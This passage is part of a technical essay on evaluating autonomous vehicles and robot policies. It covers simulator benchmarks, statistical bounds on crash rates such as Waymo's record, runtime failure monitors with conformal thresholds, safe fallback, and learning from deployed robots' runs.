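where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it wants to keep, while a and δ set how hard it accelerates. Drivers who follow this rule never look at a phone or wave someone through. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, who presented the nuPlan benchmark, warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the traffic follows a similar rule. For the delivery vehicle, the harder problem is pedestrians, who may stop, stare or step aside. A policy that does well among simulated people who always step aside could learn to push through a crowd.

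A useful check is to run the recorded human drive through the simulator. In nuPlan, the human drive scores 94 when traffic replays the recording but 80 when traffic reacts, because the recorded driver cannot respond to cars that now move differently. The drop is much larger in HUGSIM, where 81% of scenarios contain added vehicles, some of them steered to hit the car. Gao and colleagues found that the human drive in HUGSIM scores 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. A learned policy's low score in such scenarios may therefore be a poor measure of its everyday driving.

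Models also tend to do best in the simulator their developers used. Gao and colleagues found that five models passed 64% of turns on average in the simulator where their developers had trained them or reported results, and 36% in the other two. Within one simulator, replacing the low-level controller halved the number of turns one policy passed. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) shows that implementation details, such as how the software divides a drive into segments, largely determine Bench2Drive's comfort score.

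The best test of a simulator is whether it ranks policies in the same order as real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares the two rankings for six versions of the company's driving policy, using a simulator that generates its scenes with a learned model. The simulator's ranking matched real-vehicle tests for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The negative sign presumably means that higher simulator scores went with fewer such events on the road. Six versions from one company is a small sample, and the agreement may not hold for a policy of a different design, but most simulator studies include no comparison with real vehicles.

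*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. The delivery team could use recordings from held-out streets to discard poor policies, then run the rest in a simulator with both replayed and reacting pedestrians. It should also test three or four policies on a real street, with an operator ready to take over, including at least one that did badly in simulation. If the policies rank differently on the street than in simulation, the team should correct the simulator before using it to choose the next policy.

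## Estimating failure rates while software and roads change

After a policy passes its tests, the delivery team lets it drive and counts what goes wrong. Collisions should be rare, so the team may have to estimate the risk from a record with no collisions.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every drive has the same probability p of ending in a collision, independently of all the others. The chance of n drives without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

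(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This bound is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3.0, and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 2,000 drives without a collision, the team can say that the collision rate is at most about 0.15%, or one drive in 667.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive

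n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

Testing takes more miles if the cars do cause deaths. If they cause them at about the human rate, estimating their rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If they are 20% safer than human drivers, a study needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the reported human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone.

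Soon after the report appeared, a member of a system-safety mailing list worked out that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced.

### How fleets break the assumptions

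If the miles are independent but some are riskier than others, the rule of three still gives a valid bound on the average risk over the miles driven. The bound applies to the next million miles only if they have the same mix of risks. Four things commonly change the mix or make the miles dependent.

Software updates are the most frequent change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same software version that the claim covers. Under that rule, a company that drives 275 million miles without a death, split evenly across ten releases, can count only 27.5 million miles for each release. The upper bound on the death rate for any one release is then about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

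Expansion changes which roads a fleet drives on. A fleet that starts on wide suburban streets, then adds a dense city centre and later freeways, has driven most of its past miles in the easiest places.

Crashes can also cluster, because every car runs the same model. If one trigger, such as an unusual road closure, causes m crashes on average, a fleet is more likely to have a clean record by luck, and the upper bound grows from 3/n to 3m/n. With m = 5, the 275 million miles become nearly 1.4 billion. The thirteen incidents behind Waymo's June 2026 recall fell on three days, which suggests that such clusters are realistic. For a fault that could stop the whole fleet at once, the number of trials is closer to the number of days in service. A thousand days without such a fault are still consistent with one every 11 months, however many cars were on the road.

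A company can lower its fleet's crash rate by leaving places where its cars do badly. Suppose a fleet drives equal distances in two cities, with one crash per million miles in the first and three in the second. If it leaves the second city, its overall rate falls from two crashes per million miles to one, even though the cars drive no better. Leaving may be the right decision for safety, but the lower rate does not show that the cars are ready to return.

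### A steady rate that hides a tenfold risk

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi fleet drives 50 million miles in a quarter and has 50 crashes, or 1.00 per million miles. In the next quarter it drives the same distance, but 1% of the miles are on freeways at night, where its crash rate is ten times higher. A software update also cuts the crash rate on the original roads by 9%.

| | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Expected crashes |
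|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, old roads | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Second quarter, old roads | 49.5 | 0.91 | 45 |
| Second quarter, freeways at night | 0.5 | 10.00 | 5 |
| Second quarter, all roads | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

The pooled rate does not change. Even without the update it would have risen only to 1.09, and a count of 50 varies by about seven from quarter to quarter by chance alone. If freeway driving then grows to 10% of the company's miles, the pooled rate rises to 1.8.

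Counting freeway crashes separately would have revealed the problem in the first quarter of freeway driving. At the old rate, the expected number of crashes in half a million miles is 0.5, and the chance of five or more is about 0.02%. But this works only for common crashes. If serious crashes occur once per 100 million miles on the old roads and ten times as often on freeways at night, the expected number in half a million miles is 0.05. At that mileage, the company would most likely see none for several years.

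### Matching human drivers by place and road

Comparing a fleet with human drivers on the same streets removes some of the effect of expansion. Waymo publishes and regularly updates such a comparison. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Human crash rates are higher in dense districts, so the company weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

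A fleet counts its own crashed cars, so the human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate and make the fleet look much worse.

Crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's human-driver benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could have twice as many injury crashes per mile and still have improved relative to human drivers.

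The benchmark cannot yet adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also adjusts only for conditions that are difficult for people. Human drivers seldom have trouble with closed freeway lanes, so a matched benchmark would hardly change if a fleet began to encounter more of them.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo's latest results, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in five areas through June 2026. Compared with the benchmark, the cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The company counts crashes regardless of fault.

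The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. If the crashes were independent and the benchmark exact, the true reduction would lie between about 85% and 99%. The crash count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report.

The next table gives counts and upper bounds calculated from Waymo's published rates. For areas with no serious crashes, the upper bound is calculated with the rule of three.

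| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but the upper bound on its crash rate there is above the human rate, because human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

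The total mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. RAND's figure also applies only if there are no deaths and the risk per mile stays constant.

San Francisco has most of the weight in the pooled injury figure. The city accounted for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because its benchmark is high. The reduction was 90% there, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles.

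### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covers driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's drove about 50 million miles. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included doubtful cases in the count. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers on similar roads. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

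The two studies agree that Waymo's average is better, but how much better depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area and Waymo's reflects the streets its cars use. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one.

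In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on only two crashes. The data are consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. No driverless car was in a fatal crash during the study period, but at the human rate Waymo would have had only about one.

Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is similar to its reduction in injuries, so empty seats cannot explain most of the effect.

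The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog SF (2026) called that average far too low a bar. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company mapped in advance.

Other companies are harder to judge because they publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing driverless cars and human drivers on the share of their crashes that belongs to each type. The method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often crashes happen. Carscoops (2026) quotes Teoh's warning that the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

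### Separating periods and software versions

Cumulative figures respond slowly to change. Waymo's cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. If the injury crash rate had doubled during the last 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would still have been about 79%.

Looking at each period separately solves this but leaves fewer crashes to count. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. But those rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so the true change could be anything from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. Waymo also cites small crash counts as its reason for pooling its software releases, and adds that safety researchers often pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology.

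A compromise is to let each city and version have its own rate but pull poorly measured rates towards the average. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, does this for insurers with the model

log λ = β₀ + β·x + α(city) + γ(version) + δ(city, version)

where λ is the crash rate, x describes local conditions such as rain and traffic signals, and the last three terms are adjustments that the model keeps small unless the data support them. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026. In a simpler calculation of the same kind, Austin's own rate of 10.2 per million miles received a weight of only 12%, which pulled the estimate down to 6.1, near the overall average of 5.6.

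Jang also left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate did far worse than the models with city adjustments, especially for Phoenix, where crashes were much rarer. With data from only four cities, the forecast for a hypothetical launch in Miami was very uncertain, ranging from 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles.

The estimates for each software version are less useful because Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by version. In Jang's model, the most common version appears to crash about 14 times as often as its predecessor, but that gap probably reflects the missing mileage data more than worse driving.

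A developer can try to carry evidence forward from one software version to the next instead of estimating each version from scratch. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road miles with earlier evidence about the design and assumes the least favourable case for anything that evidence doesn't cover. Later work extends the method to software updates. If a company can show that an update makes no situation riskier, the old miles still count towards the bound for the new version; otherwise the count restarts from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that each version needs some road testing of its own, even after a trend of improvement, because a release can be worse than the one before.

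In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend calculating reliability within a narrow slice of operation, such as one software version on dry city streets by day at 10–15 metres per second. Even within such a slice, they call the i.i.d. assumption "only approximate, at best". They also show that the operational log must record the type of each failure. For a safety monitor, braking unnecessarily and failing to brake are very different errors, and a log that doesn't distinguish them can make the monitor look safer than it is, even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

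### Why a good average does not bound a rare risk

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, over the streets and software versions the record covers. A passenger on an ordinary trip in Phoenix can reasonably rely on that evidence. For an uncommon condition, the strength of the evidence depends on the condition's share of the miles. If the average rate is at most r and the condition makes up a share s of the miles, the rate within the condition is at most r/s.

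For serious crashes, r is about 0.03 per million miles. In a condition that accounts for one mile in 10,000, the rate could be as high as 290 per million, about 1,400 times the human average. Even if we knew that none of the serious crashes happened in that condition, the rule of three would lower the upper bound only to 110 per million, because the fleet would have driven only about 27,000 miles in it.

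If a condition is absent from the data, s is zero and there is no bound. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so the 95% figure does not apply to the closed-lane incidents that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways.

A company can still limit the harm while it learns by driving few miles in a new condition at first. Suppose its fleet has serious crashes there at ten times the human rate, or 2.1 per million miles. The expected number of serious crashes is 0.02 over the first 10,000 miles and about two over a million. The company therefore needs evidence from the early miles before it expands, so it has to count minor crashes and near misses in the new condition separately from those in other conditions.

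## Noticing change in service and falling back safely

A company can count near misses separately in a new condition only after a person or system recognises that the condition is new. A vehicle in service must recognise the change early enough to act. Engineers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). A runtime monitor is software that looks for such inputs, or for signs of failure, while a machine works.

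### Which changes deserve an alarm

A monitor that stops a delivery vehicle whenever its camera images look unusual would stop it throughout December, because Christmas lights make every image unusual even though the pavement hasn't moved. The same monitor would let the vehicle drive onto a thin film of ice, which hardly changes the image but can multiply the stopping distance.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a shift in the data by its effect on the whole system. In one example, a delivery drone's camera network fails to recognise an unfamiliar species of bird. If the bird is far away, the error probably has no consequences, but missing a nearby tree could cause a crash.

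The timing of errors matters too, because a planner can often tolerate one missed detection but not a long run of them. The pedestrian detector from the earlier example is wrong in 2% of frames. If its errors were independent, the chance of five consecutive wrong frames would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. With a correlation time of 5 seconds at 10 frames per second, the chance is about 1.8%, assuming that each error depends only on the frame before. Sinha and colleagues regard reliably detecting harmful shifts during operation, without an i.i.d. assumption, as a largely open problem.

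### Distance from the training data

The oldest kind of monitor measures how far an input lies from the training examples. It usually works on the network's internal features, a list of numbers e that summarises the image, because distances between raw pixels mean little. The Mahalanobis distance D is a common choice:

D² = (e − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − m)

Here m is the average of the training features and S is their covariance matrix. Dividing by S gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied a lot.

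For robot policies, engineers can also store features from failed runs, and use the distance to the successes minus the distance to the failures as a failure score. *SAFE* (2025) tested this on VLAs in simulation. It reports the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The Mahalanobis version averaged 80% on tasks in its training data and 67% on new tasks. General-purpose robots often succeed at tasks they have never seen, so unfamiliar features are a poor sign of failure.

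Distance monitors also miss concept drift, because changes such as tyre wear don't alter the images. The delivery vehicle can detect such changes by comparing the expected and measured effects of its commands. If a brake command that used to slow it at 1.5 metres per second squared now slows it at only 1.0 at several stops in a row, something about the tyres, the load or the surface has changed. This check needs no human labels, because the next speed reading provides the label.

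### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several copies of a network from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree where the training data were plentiful and can differ more elsewhere. The method fails when all the copies have learnt the same mistake from the same data.

Running five copies of a VLA would be slow, so researchers usually draw several actions from a single model and measure their spread. STAC, a method from 2024, compares the unexecuted part of the robot's last plan with the start of the new one. A large difference suggests that the policy keeps changing its plan. On new tasks in the *SAFE* tests, STAC scored 85% with one VLA, the best of any method there, and 48% with another, slightly worse than guessing. Drawing ten actions instead of one made the two models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

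Disagreement can be harmless, as when a policy's outputs are split between passing a bollard on the left and on the right. Outputs can also agree while the robot is failing. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs that miss an object and then smoothly carry the empty gripper to the destination, perhaps because the arm's position looks right for that stage of the task.

### Detectors trained on failures

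A third group of monitors learns to recognize failure from recorded runs. The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that reads the VLA's internal features and outputs a failure score. It takes less than a millisecond per step and averaged 78% on new tasks.

These percentages describe whole runs, so an alarm after the cup has hit the floor still counts as a success. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit a detector only for alarms at or before the moment of failure. They also train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed run before that moment. The other labelling schemes they tried lowered early detection by 24% to 50% on their main simulated benchmark.

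The table shows each detector's score, the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score about 20.

| Detector | Familiar tasks, simulation | New skill, simulation | Familiar tasks, real arm | New task, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
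| STAC | 24.6 | 21.5 | – | – |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

In simulation, the distance detector performs best on familiar tasks but no better than chance on a new skill. Learned detectors keep some of their advantage on the new skill, but on the real arm they barely beat chance on a new task.

A monitor can also be trained without any failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, fit a linear formula that estimates from a VLA's features what fraction of the task remains. The alarm score is

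s = (estimated fraction remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the formula still estimates 80% remaining after 10, the score is 0.3. They compared it with other monitors in simulation, with each threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught by 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
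|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every monitor missed at least 23% of failures altogether, and none caught more than 37% by the halfway point. Average detection time can hide these weaknesses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a low detection time by flagging very few runs or by flagging every run immediately.

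On a real robot arm, the progress probe had the highest average score of the monitors tested, at 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. But it scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, and that rose to 0.84 when the task was left out of its training. With only 20 test runs per task, these results are weak evidence about any one task.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the robot gets better. Suppose a monitor catches 58% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of good runs, roughly what VLA-TuG achieved on familiar simulated tasks at one setting. More than half of the runs in that benchmark failed, so most alarms were real. If a robot fails in only 2% of its runs, the share of alarms that are real is

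0.02 × 0.58 / (0.02 × 0.58 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 11%

Staff who find nothing wrong eight or nine times out of ten may stop looking.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose the delivery vehicle predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds. From 99 recorded encounters, the team takes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path in each one, and sorts the 99 distances. For a miss rate α of 10%, the rule picks number

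k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

If the 90th smallest distance is 1.2 metres, the vehicle plans to stay more than 1.2 metres from the predicted path. The next pedestrian will stay within 1.2 metres of that path with at least 90% probability.

The proof assumes only that the 100 encounters, old and new, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It requires no model of how people walk. The new distance is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. I.i.d. data always meet this condition. The team uses one number per encounter because consecutive frames are not exchangeable. Even with exchangeable encounters, the 90% is an average over all conditions, so the chance could be 95% by day and 60% at night.

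For a failure detector, engineers take the highest score in each successful run and set the threshold in the same way. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this limit also holds only if the calibration and test runs are exchangeable, although researchers routinely calibrate on known tasks and test on new ones.

Podolinsky and colleagues set a false-alarm target of 20%. A constant threshold produced 19% false alarms on familiar tasks and 37% on new ones, while a threshold that varied during the run produced 18% and 31%. They also tried a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support both a false-alarm limit and a minimum rate of early detection. It found an acceptable threshold in only half of the 14 experiments. In those, false alarms on new tasks averaged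 15.5%, but the detector caught just 37% of failures in time, compared with 62% for the constant threshold across all 14. Finding no acceptable threshold is still useful, because the team learns before deployment that the monitor cannot meet their requirements.

### Adjusting the threshold during service

Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to keep adjusting the margin in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each prediction, the system updates the miss rate it aims for:

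αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, errₜ is 1 if the pedestrian left the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower αₜ gives a wider margin. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each success raises αₜ by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045. The margins below are invented:

| Encounter | αₜ | Margin | Pedestrian | αₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.20 m | Inside | 0.105 |
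| 2 | 0.105 | 1.18 m | Inside | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 1.16 m | Outside | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 1.40 m | Outside | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.90 m | Outside | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | Unlimited | Inside | −0.020 |

Summing the updates over T encounters shows that the average of errₜ differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_(T+1))/(γT). Since αₜ can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, the difference is at most (0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 1,000 encounters, the miss rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) stresses that this result requires no assumptions about how the data arise, so it holds under any kind of drift. It does require engineers to let αₜ go below 0 and above 1.

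The guarantee covers only the average, so the rule could meet its target over the year even if all the misses fell on evenings when pupils leaving a school fill the pavement. After 100 encounters the bound is 19 percentage points, which is too loose to help a vehicle on its first day in a new town. The margin also widens only after a miss, and the first miss may cause a collision.

If the margin grows without limit, the planner has no permitted path. In the crowd simulations of *CoCoNav* (2026), the adaptive margins repeatedly did this after a distribution shift, and a planner that used them reached its goal in only 20% of runs. Two methods that kept the margin bounded succeeded in every run. Some planners avoid the problem by estimating the margin with a network, but this reintroduces ordinary prediction errors. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk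 Control* (2026) reports that a robot using such an estimate fell slightly short of its 99% safety target.

### When people react to the margin

Acting on a warning can make it wrong, because pedestrians respond to the vehicle's new behaviour. If the delivery vehicle starts to keep two metres away from pedestrians instead of one, some of them will walk through the gap. Their paths will no longer resemble those in the 99 recorded encounters, so the exchangeability assumption behind the margin will no longer hold. Recording new encounters gives a new margin, which changes the vehicle's behaviour and then the pedestrians' again.

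Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose driving, recalibrating the margin, and driving again with the new margin until it settles. Suppose that when the vehicle uses a margin of r metres, the encounters with pedestrians it then records require a margin of 0.6 + 0.5r metres. Starting from 0.4 metres, the margin goes to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, and approaches 1.2. The changes shrink because each extra metre of margin raises the required margin by only half a metre. If it raised the required margin by 1.2 metres, the margin would grow without limit. More generally, Binny and Dixit prove that the margin converges when the planner's sensitivity to the margin times the margin's sensitivity to the data is below 1.

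The method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two or three interacting agents. Its guarantee applies only once the cycle has settled. In the example, the vehicle drives its first round with a margin of 0.4 metres when it needs 0.8.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, approach from the cautious side and aim for safety in every round. They start with a margin known to be large enough, say 2 metres, and record how far people actually stray. Before changing the policy, they add an allowance for people's reactions:

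new margin ≥ q + β·(largest change in the vehicle's commands)

Here q is the margin calibrated under the old policy, and β is the most a pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the commands. If q is 1.2 metres, β is 2 and no acceleration command changes by more than 0.2 metres per second squared, a margin of 1.6 metres is safe for the next round. The vehicle can then collect new data and tighten the margin again.

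The weak point is β, which nobody has measured for real pedestrians. The proof assumes that small changes in the vehicle's motion cause only small changes in the pedestrians' motion, but a tiny difference in the vehicle's speed may determine whether a person crosses or waits. The method's formula also requires more than 150 runs before every policy update to hold the miss rate to 10% with 95% confidence in the calibration. And the planner fixes all its commands at the start of a run, which would not work on a busy street.

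*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar sensitivity bounds for groups of robots that share the calibration work. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) addresses how people react to the robot. A policy trained on the assumption that nobody makes way is safe but slow, while one trained on the assumption that everybody does may hit people who don't. The proposed system estimates from each person's recent movement whether they are responding to the robot, and uses the estimate to adjust an otherwise fixed, cautious policy. This offers no guarantee, but it allows for differences between people on the same pavement.

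### What to do after an alarm

A monitor can detect failures accurately and still do little to help a robot recover from them. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) monitored a policy that predicts images of the next few moments and then derives its actions from them. Their monitor compares those images with what the camera sees, and it scored 0.992 out of 1 at separating failed runs from successful ones. After an alarm, a vision-language model gives the policy text instructions for correcting the problem. Task success rose only from 97.85% to 98.10% on one simulated benchmark and from 72.60% to 72.98% on a harder one.

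Peng and colleagues gained far more with a simpler monitor, which detects a failed grasp when the gripper has been commanded to hold something but the force sensor reads almost zero. A separate policy then tries again. It was trained by reinforcement learning starting from such failures, so it takes over in a situation it has been trained on. On a real robot, this raised the success rates of two VLAs by 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points, though part of the gain may come from training separate policies for grasping and carrying.

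When a machine has no practised way to recover, slowing down is often the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and lets the sensors capture twice as many frames per metre. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone should likewise avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. On a freeway, though, a car moving much slower than the traffic is itself a hazard.

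Asking a human works well for a robot arm that can pause. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the predicted type of failure to decide whether to stop, retry or hand over. Asking a human works less well when many machines need help at once. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help every 100 minutes and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, five operators are busy. If a storm makes all 1,000 vehicles ask within five minutes, the company needs 100 operators. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo said that a surge of confirmation requests from its cars caused a backlog, and some cars stood waiting in the road. A company that staffs its control room as if requests were independent will have too few operators when one event affects many vehicles.

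The company can also act before any alarm by restricting where and when its machines operate, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. This works for conditions that can be identified in advance from a map or forecast. It also makes monitoring easier, because the machines encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm can usually stop safely where it is, but not if it is holding a pan of hot oil. A walking robot that stops mid-stride falls over. A drone has to land, and Sinha and colleagues point out that its designers must make sure it does not land on a busy road when its sensing is impaired.

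Even a manoeuvre designed to be safe can injure someone if the machine has misclassified its situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, a standard fallback after a collision, and dragged her about six metres.

For the delivery vehicle, the worst place to stop is halfway across a road. An eight-metre crossing takes just over five seconds, and none of the monitors above can be relied on to give five seconds' warning. The vehicle should therefore leave the kerb only if it could still reach the other side after losing its main camera. For that, it needs a backup system with its own sensors, such as wheel counters to hold a straight line and an ultrasonic sensor to detect obstacles. If both systems depended on the same camera,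 low sun could disable them together. The team also has to test the backup on real crossings with the camera covered, because the backup will run too rarely in normal service to show whether it works.

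## Improving deployed robots from their own experience

A team can use the recordings of every alarm, takeover and failed run to train the next policy. For the delivery vehicle, these recordings include the edge of the kerb, which the operators' log lacked. But the training data now depend on the policy, so a bad update can spoil the data for the next one.

### From one policy to the next

Robots run the current policy and record what happens. People mark each run as a success or a failure, reset the scene, and in some systems take control when a robot has difficulty. A central computer trains a new policy on the recordings, the robots load it, and the cycle repeats.

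Training the policy to copy all of its own runs would only teach the robot to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, notes in *π∗0.6* (2025), its announcement of the RECAP method. Training therefore needs a signal of which actions helped. It also needs something to stop the policy drifting from round to round.

### RECAP: marking actions as better or worse than expected

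Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, the research paper on the same system, first train a value function. Each time step earns a reward of −1, a successful ending earns 0 and a failed one a large penalty. For a run that is going well, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

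A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left when it starts to smooth a sleeve. Ten steps later, the value function predicts 85 more. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot has saved five steps. If it crumples the shirt instead and now needs 130 more steps, the advantage is −40.

The method then turns this number into a text label, which the VLA receives as an extra input. Actions above a threshold get "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". When a human takes over, their actions always get the positive label. The VLA trains on all the actions, so it learns from bad ones without adopting them. When the trained policy is used, the label is always positive. In theory, if the advantages are right, restricting the policy to above-threshold actions in this way makes it outperform the policy that collected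 the data.

To avoid drift, each round of training starts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far for the task. A round takes about 200 hours on one H100 GPU, on average.

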